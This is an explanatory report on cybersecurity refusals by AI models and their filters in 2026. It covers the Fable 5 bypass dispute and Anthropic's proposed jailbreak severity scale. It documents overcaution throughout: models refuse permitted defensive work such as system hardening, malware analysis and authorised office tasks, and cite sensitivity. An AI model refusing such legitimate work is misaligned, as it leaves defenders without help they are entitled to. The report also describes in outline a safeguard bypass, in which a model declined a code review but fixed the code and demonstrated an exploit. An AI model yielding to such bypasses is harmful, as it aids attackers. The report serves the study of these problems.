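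A filter that blocks fewer requests may be making fewer mistakes, or it may be letting through requests it should block. Suppose Fable 5.1 blocks 100 cybersecurity requests and Fable 5.2 blocks only 40 of them. If 70 of the original blocks were mistakes, the new filter could have removed 60 mistakes and still blocked the 30 requests that were correctly blocked before. If only 50 were mistakes, it must have let through at least 10 requests that the old policy meant to block. Harmful requests are usually rare enough for most blocks to be mistakes, so the first explanation is plausible, but Anthropic's percentages alone can't confirm it.

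The reduction is also unlikely to help everyone equally. Fable 5.2 still blocks penetration testing and exploit creation, so a professional tester may see little change. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) directs organisations that need to do this work to the company's verification programmes, through which they can apply for Mythos 5.2.

In September, Anthropic justified the wide margin by citing the model's greater hacking ability. By November the model was stronger again. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of 1,829 previously published vulnerabilities in Anthropic's test, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. Blocking still decreased, so Anthropic had either built a more accurate classifier or accepted more risk. Anthropic's statement about robustness supports the first explanation.

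Three weeks later, on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. In June, Anthropic had released a powerful model before its filters were precise, and they blocked users' legitimate requests. The pause shifts the burden from users to Anthropic, which can't sell its next frontier model widely until the filters improve.

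### OpenAI, Google and Meta

OpenAI's models have been evaluated in several tests whose results can't be combined into one series. OpenAI changed its training method between o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, and the newer model gave safer answers and more often offered limited help instead of only refusing.

In Jones and colleagues' tests of website attacks, GPT-5.2 refused requests involving realistic targets about three times as often as GPT-5.1 Codex Max did, but it was no better at recognising harmless targets. Codex Max is a specialised programming model, so it is not quite a direct predecessor.

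In Saebo and colleagues' test, the later GPT-6 Astra explained nearly every vulnerability but supplied no proofs of concept. This clearly separates explaining a flaw from demonstrating it, but it also rules out low-risk demonstrations.

Jones and colleagues' single result for Gemini 3.1 Pro can't show whether Google's models have become stricter, because that would require testing at least two versions on the same tasks. For Meta, the clearest change is still CodeLlama-70B, which declined more attack requests than earlier Code Llama models but also refused far too many harmless ones.

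### More refusal, less refusal or finer distinctions?

Even tests from the same company can rank model versions differently, so no single number for strictness would capture these changes. In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% of malicious requests in Claude Code, compared with 83.6% for Opus 5. But in Anthropic's automated audit, which looks at behaviour across many simulated situations, Mythos 5.1 cooperated with misuse somewhat more readily than Opus 5 and was quicker to accept claims of authorisation that it couldn't check.

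Opus 5 matched Opus 4.8 on malicious coding requests, but it refused 93.75% of 112 harmful tasks in which it operated a computer through the screen or typed commands, up from 81.70% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic found that most of the improvement came from tasks that involved gathering information on private individuals or producing fraudulent documents.

Refusals have also become more informative. Anthropic's reviewers found that Opus 5 more often explained what was wrong with a request, where Opus 4.8 had flatly declined. Anthropic also noticed that Sonnet 5 was better than Sonnet 4.6 at separating the harmful part of a request from the parts it could safely complete. These observations come mainly from subjects other than cybersecurity. However, Opus 5's longer explanations sometimes included more operational detail than the reviewers wanted.

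The evidence from 2026 suggests that models and their filters now distinguish more finely between kinds of task, treating exploits more strictly and blocking ordinary defensive work less often. Anthropic's successive filters fit this pattern, as does GPT-6 Astra, which explains flaws that it won't demonstrate. The evidence is stronger for Claude than for other companies' models, but most of the evidence on Claude comes from Anthropic.

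Outside tests of the same filters were less favourable. In Saebo and colleagues' test, Opus 5.5 and its filters declined requests to find and explain a flaw. Many of these requests should have been allowed if Anthropic's rule for Opus 5 still applied to Opus 5.5.

There is much less evidence that newer versions are better at telling safer requests from riskier ones within one kind of task. In the same study, Opus 4.8's filters blocked lower-risk proofs of concept more often than higher-risk ones. That gap disappeared in Opus 5.5, but only because its safeguards blocked all requests of both kinds.

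## What makes a model refuse a defender?

In March 2026, Campbell and colleagues at the AI data company Scale AI published a study of how often models refuse defenders and why. They analysed 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, a US contest in which student teams defend working computer systems against professional red teams.

The researchers treated every refusal as a failure to help a legitimate defender, because the competition permits the students' work. But some of the refusals may have followed the developer's policy. For example, one of the published prompts asks for a tool that tries default passwords across a whole network, which many policies would restrict no matter who asks.

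Of the three 2024 models tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of its prompts, OpenAI's GPT-4o 10.2%, and Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%. Together they refused 291 of 2,390 prompts, or 12.2%. Since 2,390 isn't divisible by three, the models probably didn't all answer the same set, so part of the gap between them could come from differences in the prompts.

| Task | Refused |
|---|---|
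| System hardening | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

System hardening means changing a computer's settings to make it harder to attack. It is among the most purely defensive jobs in security, so its place at the top of the table is odd. The researchers don't give the number of prompts for each task, so the 43.8% refusal rate could represent as few as 7 refusals out of 16.

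The zero for log analysis also needs careful interpretation because of how a program sorted the prompts. It searched them for words such as "malware" or "firewall" and assigned each prompt to the first matching task on its list. Log analysis came last, so a question about malware in a log counted as malware analysis, and only questions that matched no earlier task remained under log analysis.

### What counted as a refusal

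Another program found the refusals by searching the responses for typical phrases, including apologies, references to guidelines and warnings about misuse. Campbell and colleagues' count included flat refusals, refusals with an explanation, and generic advice with no detail the student could act on. That last group is closer to bounded assistance. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026), a summary for Scale's website, describes the whole 12.2% as outright refusals, but the paper's definition is broader.

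The program made many mistakes. Three of the researchers read 200 responses and judged 35% of them to be refusals, while the program flagged 50%. The program's labels matched theirs on 80% of the responses. These figures imply that the program flagged 100 responses, of which 65 were refusals and 35 weren't, and missed another 5 refusals.

The published rates aren't necessarily upper bounds, though the researchers conclude that they are. The program flagged half of this sample but only 12.2% of the full set, so the sample can't have been typical. If the same error rates applied to all 2,390 responses, about 100 of the 291 counted refusals would be mistakes, and the program would have missed about 100 others. The overall rate would stay near 12%, but a third of the refusals used in every comparison would be mislabeled. This estimate is rough because the figure for missed refusals depends on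 just five responses.

These errors may also make attack vocabulary seem to cause more refusals than it does. Under the program's rules, a complete answer can count as a refusal if it warns that a method could be misused, and a model is probably more likely to add such a warning when the prompt mentions an exploit.

### How many refusals do attack words explain?

Campbell and colleagues searched the prompts for 11 words associated with attacks, such as "exploit", "payload" and "shell". The models refused 30.5% of the prompts that contained at least one of these words and 11.2% of the rest, a ratio of 2.72. The researchers conclude that attack-related vocabulary drives refusals.

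The published rates make it possible to work out how many refusals these words could account for. If *x* is the share of prompts that contain an attack word, then:

30.5% × *x* + 11.2% × (1 − *x*) = 12.2%

This gives an *x* of about 5%. The following whole numbers fit all the published rates:

| Prompts | Refused | Not refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an attack word | 36 | 82 | 118 |
| Without one | 255 | 2,017 | 2,272 |
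| All | 291 | 2,099 | 2,390 |

Prompts with attack words account for only about one in eight of the 291 refusals, and some of those would probably have happened anyway. If the models had refused these 118 prompts at the same rate as the others, there would still have been 13 refusals. The words themselves therefore caused at most 23 refusals, and without them the overall rate would have fallen from 12.2% to no lower than 11.2%.

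Even 23 may be too many, because the two groups contain different prompts that students happened to write, although the paper calls them "semantically equivalent". A student who uses the word "exploit" is often asking about an exploit, and a model may refuse because of that subject, whatever the wording. The paper describes rewriting refused prompts to remove the attack words, which would have tested this directly, but reports no results for the rewrites.

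### Keywords and meaning

Campbell and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict which prompts the models would refuse. They measured accuracy by AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen refused prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen answered prompt, with a tie counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

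The counts above show why attack words predict refusal so poorly. When a refused prompt is paired with an answered one, attack words can't separate the two in about 85% of pairs, usually because neither prompt contains any. Only the refused prompt has an attack word in about 12% of pairs, and only the answered one does in about 3%, which gives an AUC of about 0.54. The researchers got 0.572 when they combined attack words with claims of authorisation. Task category did no better, at 0.569, which suggests that tasks with very high refusal rates made up a small part of the data.

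A classifier that used embeddings scored 0.827. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Adding the researchers' labels for features such as vocabulary and authorisation raised the score only to 0.842. Refused prompts also tended to resemble one another. On average, the models refused 32.7% of the ten prompts closest in meaning to a refused prompt, compared with 12.3% of the ten closest to an answered prompt.

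The researchers infer that models learn to refuse requests that resemble harmful ones in meaning, which differs from claiming that particular words trigger refusals. Campbell's summary gives the words more weight, with Campbell arguing that once they appear, models often don't reason more deeply about intent. The classifiers better support the explanation based on meaning.

But an embedding also reflects the words in a text, including ones that aren't on the researchers' list, such as "malware" and "password". The comparison shows that the 11 words on the list can't explain most refusals, but a longer list might have done much better.

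In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) suggest how training could make a model refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. A model that learns to refuse a request for help breaking into an office filing cabinet to steal documents may come to associate refusal with filing cabinets, offices and fetching documents, as well as with theft. A malware analyst would face the same problem, because an analyst's questions share most of their subject matter with requests to write malware.

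To test this, the researchers rewrote harmful training examples as harmless requests on the same subjects. A version of Llama 3 that rarely refused anything turned down 4% of these rewrites. After training on the harmful originals and ordinary harmless requests, it refused 71%. The refusal rate was lower, at 45%, for rewrites that had less in common with the originals.

Xue and colleagues then trained models to answer the harmless rewrites. After training on 248 of them, Llama 3 refused 59% of a set of difficult borderline requests, compared with almost 100% when the harmless training examples were about 22,000 general requests. But it also failed to refuse 8% of the harmful requests in one test, up from 1%. These were small, old models with simple safety training, so the percentages don't apply to commercial products. The experiment still gives a plausible reason why models may refuse tasks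 such as malware analysis.

Individual words can still affect whether a model refuses. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) tested eight open-weight models with up to 27 billion parameters in *Which Words a Model Fears*. They added one unrelated word associated with harm to harmful requests that all eight models had answered, which raised the refusal rate by 10 to 49 percentage points, depending on the model. In a separate test on harmless requests that the models had refused, replacing one carefully chosen word with a synonym lowered the refusal rate by 3 to 28 points, while replacing an unimportant word changed it by at most 2 points.

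This is better evidence about the effect of words than the competition study, because each comparison uses the same request with and without the change. Words related to hacking had a weaker effect than slurs and sexual terms in the model that the researchers studied most closely.

When that model refused a harmless request because of an added word, its reply nearly always treated the word as part of what the user wanted. The word had changed the request's apparent meaning, so vocabulary and meaning can both explain the same refusal. A defender who uses an attacker's term may also be changing what the request appears to mean.

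### Why claiming permission can backfire

In the competition study, the models refused more often when a prompt contained a sign of authorisation, such as "blue team" or the name of the competition. They refused 21.8% of these prompts and 11.6% of the others. Campbell and colleagues suggest that mentioning authorisation may signal to the model that the request is sensitive, or that the model may have learned to distrust such claims because people often make false ones in jailbreaks.

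A simpler possibility is that people explain themselves when they know a request sounds bad. A student has no reason to mention the competition when asking how to read a log, but does when asking for an attack tool. Claims of authorisation would then be more common in the more dangerous requests, and the models would refuse those requests more often even if the claims had no effect.

The labels are also crude. The list of signs includes "our network", "competition" and "defender", but "Defender" is also part of the name of Microsoft's antivirus software. A student who asked about that software may have been labelled as claiming authorisation.

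To separate the claim's effect from the task's, the researchers had a language model rewrite the prompts without the claim. The refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, which suggests that the claim itself causes some refusals. But only about 6% of prompts contained a claim, so the drop amounts to roughly ten responses. In the one example the paper prints, the rewrite also changed other wording.

Chance could also account for some of the fall. The paper describes rewriting "refused prompts". If the researchers retested only those prompts, the refusal rate could not have risen, and it could have fallen even without the rewriting, because models sometimes answer a request they refused the first time. Resending the refused prompts unchanged would have shown how much of the fall was due to chance, but the paper reports no such test.

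Campbell and colleagues found their highest refusal rate, 50.0%, among prompts with both an attack word and a claim of authorisation. The published rates imply that there were about ten such prompts, of which the models refused five. That sample is too small to show that the two features reinforce each other.

A controlled experiment in another field provides stronger evidence. In *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026) gave four small open-weight models 1,000 harmless requests on sensitive subjects such as violence and crime. They sent each request once by itself and once after stating that the user was a defence lawyer or worked for a national supreme court. Three of the models refused 2 to 20 times as often when the legal role was stated. The exception was Qwen 3, which hardly ever refused.

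Two of the models refused more often after a claim of legal authority than after a known jailbreak prompt. The effect also appeared with real court judgments. Llama 3.1 refused to extract information from 18.8% of 1,652 English paragraphs without the court role and from 69.0% with it.

In this experiment, the requests with the claim were no more dangerous than those without it, so the students' tendency to explain themselves can't account for the result. But the experiment didn't include an unrelated occupation. The models may have refused because mentioning a defence lawyer or a court suggested criminal law, and a claim of authority about another subject might have less effect.

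In a similar comparison using security work, Li, Qiu and colleagues (*Beyond Refusal*, 2026) asked Google's open-weight Gemma 4 31B to repair 59 real vulnerabilities in Java programs, wording each request three ways.

| Wording of the request | Usable patches | Complete repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary code review | 32 | 2 |
| Security review with permission | 13 | 0 |
| Professional security terms | 8 | 0 |

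The researchers counted a patch as usable if their software could extract it from the response. Some of the unusable responses may have been refusals, but others may have been badly formatted or incomplete, so the table doesn't show a refusal rate, although the result is much the same for a defender who needs a repair.

The effect was far smaller on tasks that required only a diagnosis. When Li and colleagues asked the model to detect, classify or locate flaws, it gave a usable answer about 97% of the time. However, its accuracy in naming the type of flaw fell from 23% after an ordinary request to about 17% after either of the others.

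Models react differently to claims of permission. Zhang and colleagues inserted single words related to authorisation or defence into requests, which neither lowered refusals nor clearly raised them. In Saebo and colleagues' test of newer commercial models, mentioning a client's penetration test made Claude Opus 5.5 stricter but GPT-5.6 Terra more permissive. There is fairly good evidence that such claims backfire with small open-weight models. For the leading commercial models, the evidence supports only the conclusion that claiming permission is an unreliable way to get help.

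Refusals sometimes include a reason for rejecting the user's claim. In an example from Jones and colleagues, a user who claimed to be a website's security engineer asked Claude Code to test the site's login system. Claude refused because it couldn't verify the user's authorisation. This was the right decision, since the researchers were playing an attacker.

### When the permission is real

If models refuse because they can't check claims of permission, verified permission should help. *SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 135 pairs of office tasks, such as sending a client list to a colleague. The tasks in each pair differed in only one fact, such as whether the user's account had permission for the action. A model passed only if it carried out the authorised task and declined the unauthorised one.

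Ten leading models passed 5.8% of the pairs when they had no information about permission. They passed 49% when the surrounding software specified who had written each instruction and what the user was allowed to do. They improved because they declined more of the unauthorised tasks. On average, the models failed to complete between 37% and 39% of the authorised tasks, whatever information they received. When they gave a reason, it was most often that the material was sensitive.

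These tasks didn't involve hacking, and some failures had causes other than refusal, such as running out of turns. Even so, the result suggests that verified permission alone may not be enough. A model also has to treat permission as a reason to proceed with a sensitive task, and many current models evidently don't do so consistently.

The standing instructions for automated security agents often state that the agents have permission. Campbell and colleagues warn that such statements could increase refusals, and that an agent may not be able to rephrase a request as a person would. They didn't test any agents.

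### Do newer models still refuse defenders?

The models in the competition study are now well out of date. The newer models that Yang and colleagues tested rarely refused forum questions outright and fully answered almost all the benign ones. If the 12.2% refusal rate still applied to ordinary defensive questions, the benign ones should have produced many more refusals. The comparison is inexact, though, because the forum questions differ from what a student types during an attack.

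Wording still affects whether a model refuses, as Linder and colleagues showed by introducing the same request in two ways. A refusal earlier in the conversation also has an effect.

Filters outside the model can be sensitive to wording too. *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (2026) reports an experiment in which Claude Opus 5 worked on an artificial assignment task. In one set of eight diagnostic requests, the provider's cybersecurity safeguards stopped five. This and other runs suggested that changing the identifiers in the task affected the refusals. The researchers caution that this applies to one set-up and doesn't show how the filters work in general.

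Campbell and colleagues didn't study such filters separately. Their explanations are about how a model interprets a request, so they may not apply to a separate classifier.

### How models represent refusal

Interpretability researchers study a model's internal activations to learn how it reaches a decision. They often look for a "direction", a consistent change in the activations that accompanies, for example, a harmful request or a refusal.

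*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) summarises two earlier findings. Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that a single direction controls refusal in the models they studied. Zhao and colleagues found in 2025 that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, with the harmfulness signal appearing at the end of the user's instruction and the refusal signal appearing later.

Researchers still disagree about how simple this arrangement is. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that one direction doesn't capture everything about refusal. But *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) gives some further support for the separation between harmfulness and refusal. It found that in GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the internal signal for harm clearly distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones but was almost unrelated to the signal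 for refusal. The similarity between the two signals was 0.16, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical.

A model could therefore refuse the hospital analyst for two reasons. It might misclassify the question as harmful, or it might represent the question as harmless and refuse anyway. The analyst would see the same reply in both cases, and refusal rates can't show which mistake occurred, but the developer would need a different remedy for each. Better examples of harmful and harmless requests might correct the first mistake. Correcting the second would require tying the model's refusals more closely to its assessment of harm.

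Zhang and colleagues traced how a single word affects whether Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model, refuses a request. When the model reads a word associated with harm, its activations change in a way that is mostly specific to that word and barely predicts refusal (correlation of about 0.2). Just before the model starts its answer, most such words have shifted its activations in nearly the same way, and the size of the shift predicts refusal much better (correlation of 0.65).

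By the time the model begins to answer, it has combined a word's effect with that of the rest of the request. The same word could therefore lead to a refusal in one prompt and make no difference in another. This may explain why a keyword list predicts refusals so poorly even though one word can change the decision.

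## Was asking Fable 5 to fix code a misuse?

In June 2026, the US government intervened over the effect of wording on refusals. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Amazon researchers reported a way to bypass its cybersecurity safeguards, and on 12 June the government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to suspend the model for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with an extra classifier.

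Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, reports in its paper *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that Fable 5 declined to review code for security problems but agreed to fix the same code. Officials saw this as a failure of the safeguards on a dangerous model, while Moussouris saw it as a useful answer to an ordinary defensive request. Both views are plausible, because a model has to find a flaw before fixing it.

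### From a private report to export controls

Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, took part in Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Anthropic's Mythos models to repair their own software. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the bypass. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did so that day and added that the hacking abilities of other companies' leading models were also a concern.

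The two sides disagree about what happened next. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and offered no details of the threat.

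The written order, which arrived that evening, required government approval before Anthropic gave any foreign national access to either model, even someone who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* notes that the order didn't specify the security concern.

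The order's legal basis was also in doubt. A letter from Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) describes the order as apparently a significant new use of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Fortune that Congress hadn't designed these powers for AI systems open to the public. But whether the order was lawful doesn't establish whether the bypass was dangerous.

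### What Fable 5 produced

Amazon has declined to discuss what it told the government. The public descriptions of its researchers' work come mainly from Anthropic and Moussouris, whom Anthropic had asked to review it. Both opposed the controls, so their accounts should be read with some caution, although they agree on the main facts.

The researchers used open-source code with publicly known vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted vulnerabilities. Fable 5 identified several of these flaws. Anthropic acknowledges that in one case the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. According to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, people familiar with Amazon's concerns said the concerns centred on this ability to write proofs of concept.

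The answer depends on the task under Anthropic's four categories of request, which it published in detail only after restoring the model. Fixing code is benign, searching for flaws often falls within the safety margin, and demonstrating a flaw comes close to writing an exploit, which is high-risk. The request to fix the code was therefore harmless as worded, but the most sensitive output did more than fix it.

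### The case for intervening

Kahn (2026), in *‘Fix this code’*, states the main argument for the government's side. Fable 5 had to find the vulnerabilities to fix them, so an attacker could use the same process to look for flaws. For example, an attacker could submit open-source code that a hospital uses and compare the repaired version with the original to find the flaw. If Anthropic wanted to withhold that information, its filter failed, because it blocked the review but allowed the repair.

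Officials also argued that a gap in Fable 5's safeguards mattered more than a similar gap in another model's. One told Axios that other models weren't national security threats because they hadn't passed the level of ability that Mythos had set. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, so its filters have to block public access to hacking skills much greater than an older model's. This is a good reason to examine any bypass closely, but it doesn't show that this bypass gave access to those skills.

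Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, argued that asking Fable 5 to fix code wasn't a misuse. In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), he says that only the Mythos models could turn proofs of concept into fully autonomous attacks. Fable 5 couldn't search the entire Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, for security flaws, and Amazon hadn't claimed that it could.

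A source familiar with the government's thinking also accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness". The source believed the government wouldn't have acted if the company had fixed the bypass or paused access. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, which left little time for either. But Anthropic had told officials that the bypass didn't reveal a flaw in its safety systems, and then trained a classifier to stop it. That somewhat supports the criticism, unless Anthropic made the change mainly to get the controls lifted.

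The government may have had unpublished evidence. Fortune (2026) relays a report by the news site Semafor that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the bypass. Semafor couldn't establish the basis for the suspicion, and Anthropic said the White House never raised Chinese access to Mythos in their talks. Proof that such a group had used the bypass would help explain the government's urgency, but it wouldn't show how much the group had gained.

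Earlier disagreements may have influenced the decision too. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5's release. Officials had also lost trust in Anthropic over its choice of foreign organisations to receive Mythos. The Amazon researchers' findings may therefore have triggered a decision that some officials already wanted.

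### Does it matter that other models could do the same?

Anthropic's main defence was that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. Anthropic tested weaker models on the same material, and several, including GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, found the same flaws as Fable 5. All the models it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the one exploit demonstration. In its June statement, Anthropic added that other public models could find the vulnerabilities without any bypass.

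This is a strong argument against the suspension. For these particular flaws, the suspension barely hindered attackers, because they could get the same results from other models. One of those models, Kimi K2.7, belongs to the Chinese company Moonshot AI and is beyond the reach of US export controls.

Reproducing the researchers' examples on weaker models is less convincing evidence that the bypass itself was harmless. Suppose a test contains ten flaws that every good model can find. Fable 5 and Haiku 4.5 would both score ten, even if Fable 5 could also find harder flaws that Haiku 4.5 couldn't. A better experiment would apply the same technique to flaws that Mythos 5 can find and weaker models can't, and measure how many of them Fable 5 reveals. Anthropic concluded that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but the researchers' examples can't establish this for harder flaws.

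The argument can also support more regulation. Jassy had told Bessent that all leading models were a concern, and Anthropic had found that the ability was widespread. Danny Jenkins, chief executive of the security company ThreatLocker, told Fortune about a demonstration that week in which a weaker Claude model helped infect a machine with ransomware. He concluded that the government should focus on securing computers rather than controlling models. Someone more worried about misuse could cite the same demonstration as a reason to restrict the weaker models too.

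If every developer could excuse a bypass by pointing to its competitors, the least careful company would set the standard for all of them. Whether a bypass matters when the same material is freely available elsewhere depends partly on the safeguard's purpose. Blocking such material does little to limit what attackers can do. But if the safeguard is meant to enforce a company's own policy, the failure still matters, because the same weakness could later expose something more dangerous.

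0DIN, a bounty programme that accepts jailbreaks from outside researchers, takes almost the opposite approach. Its *Jailbreak Evaluation* scores jailbreaks from 0 to 10, with higher scores for those that work on models from more companies. 0DIN counts how many models a technique can manipulate, while Anthropic asked whether other models would give the same help, with or without manipulation. A technique that works on every model is a bigger problem for the industry, even if it gives each attacker little that they couldn't already get.

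### The open letter

Stamos organised an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. According to SC Media, it was titled *On Transparent AI Cyber Protections* and addressed to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. More than 40 people had signed it by the evening of 14 June, and nearly 150 eventually did, including security leaders at Adobe, Zoom and Sophos.

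The letter argued that Mythos-class models were very good, but not uniquely good, at finding flaws and building exploits, and that the suspension had taken the best models away from defenders. These claims seem to conflict. If other models are nearly as good, defenders lose little without Fable 5, but if Fable 5 is much better, a bypass could be valuable to an attacker.

Both claims can be true if the safeguards mostly work. A defender could then use Fable 5's full ability for ordinary programming, while an attacker with this bypass would get only what other models already provide. The letter's case therefore depended on how narrow the bypass was. Moussouris, who signed it, acknowledged that the other signatories hadn't read the Amazon researchers' paper. Their signatures show that many experienced defenders valued the ability and distrusted the order, but aren't independent confirmation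 of what the researchers found.

### Can a model repair code without helping an attacker?

Moussouris made the more fundamental objection that defenders need a model to fix the flaws in a file, explain why each repair matters and write tests to confirm it works. In her view, the requests succeeded because they were defensive, and removing the model's ability to answer them would make it worse at repairing code.

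She is right that the tasks overlap. A good test of a security repair should fail on the old code and pass on the new code, so it has to trigger the flaw, which makes it very similar to a proof of concept. A model that couldn't write one would be less able to check its own repairs, and the hospital analyst might install a patch that doesn't work.

A developer can limit what a model supplies without removing the underlying ability. For example, the model could provide the repaired code and an explanation but withhold the test that demonstrates the flaw. The repaired code would still show an attacker where to look, but the attacker would have to work out how to exploit the flaw. The defender would have to write the test, which may be easy for a security team but hard for a volunteer who maintains a small program. Whether withholding the test helps defence overall depends on which side finds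 the missing step harder.

Moussouris also drew on her experience of earlier controls. In 2013, the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on exports of sensitive technology, added rules on "intrusion software" that were worded so broadly that they also covered vulnerability disclosure and the response to break-ins. Moussouris served on the US expert group that later helped to win exemptions for defensive work. The comparison is a good warning about vague definitions, but a company that runs a model on its own servers can answer one request and block the next, which export officials could not do.

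Some officials responded to Moussouris's politics instead of her technical argument. Kahn relays an Axios report that an official said the administration regarded her as a "radical Democrat". Her politics don't affect whether she described the paper correctly. Anthropic chose her to review it, which is a better reason for caution, though her account fits Anthropic's later admission that one output demonstrated an exploit.

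### The new classifier and its cost

Anthropic restored Fable 5 after working with the government on a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic says the model may still give some information in the remaining cases, but not enough detail to help an attacker. Government testers at CAISI examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, considered both extraordinarily strong.

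The 99% figure applies to one technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would stop a different one. Herrera and Nolan cite press reports that officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass. Such safeguards are probably impossible. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes a mathematical proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, that no finite set of safeguards can withstand every possible prompt. NIST is part of the Commerce Department, which imposed the controls.

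The classifier also flags more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic didn't say how many more, so outsiders can't weigh these false positives against the classifier's benefit. Even a small increase could affect many people, because programmers ask models to fix code all the time.

The new classifier's benefit is harder to see because Anthropic's apps send blocked requests to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic had found could identify the same vulnerabilities and demonstrate the same exploit. For the researchers' own examples, the classifier may do little more than move the work to another model, unless that model's own filters block it. It offers real protection only if the technique could also have gotten harder findings from Fable 5. Anthropic says its investigation found no sign of this, so the company was either being cautious about future uses or making a concession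 to get its model back.

Moussouris had warned that any attempted fix would weaken the model for defence. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she argues that the new blocks on coding and debugging proved her right. She also expects other US companies to adopt over-sensitive filters to avoid similar controls, and points out that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos. Her complaint about the blocks is well supported, since Anthropic acknowledged this drawback. But her claim that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" was too strong if she meant that no filter could block the reported technique, as the new classifier shows.

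Later in 2026, Anthropic relaxed the stricter filter and allowed ordinary users of Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 to search source code for vulnerabilities, which is close to the review that Fable 5 had declined in the Amazon test. This suggests the original refusal was at least as questionable as the repair that followed. The filters still made mistakes, and in October Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) described reducing false positives for secure coding as ongoing work.

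Besides the classifier, the settlement included Anthropic's promise to give the government earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, and faster warnings about serious jailbreaks. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described the result as a fragile truce. The settlement left open how the two sides would decide whether the next bypass was serious.

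### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

To help answer that question, Anthropic proposed a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale. It is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, so the company whose findings started the dispute is also helping to write the rules for later ones. The scale uses four criteria:

| Criterion | What it measures | Lower score | Higher score |
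|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools | Other tools or weaker models give the same help | Even experts work much faster |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack it works for | It works for one vulnerability | It works for many |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort turns the technique into an attack | It takes skilled prompting and many attempts | It works almost at once |
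| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can learn the technique | Finding it takes months of specialist work | It is already public |

The four scores add up to an initial level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors may raise the initial level but can't lower it. They might raise it if a narrow jailbreak revealed a dangerous unknown flaw in widely used software, or if the developer had no quick way to stop the technique.

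Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes two examples of Anthropic's ratings. Anthropic rates a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many kinds of attack as CJS-4. It rates a basic example of SQL injection, an attack on databases, as CJS-0 if it resembles those in common tutorials.

Anthropic also illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a critical vulnerability in a Java logging component used by a huge number of programs. The example assumes that no other tool could find the flaw in December 2021. If a jailbreak had led a model to find it then, the capability gain would have been large and the jailbreak severe. If a jailbreak leads a model to find the same flaw today, the capability gain is zero, because the flaw is famous and attackers can detect it with any scanner.

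A jailbreak with zero capability gain is rated CJS-0, whatever it would have scored on the other criteria. If Anthropic was right that weaker models could do everything Fable 5 did for the Amazon researchers, the researchers' technique would probably get this rating, even though it was simple and worked on more than one flaw. The draft therefore turns Anthropic's main argument in the dispute into a scoring rule.

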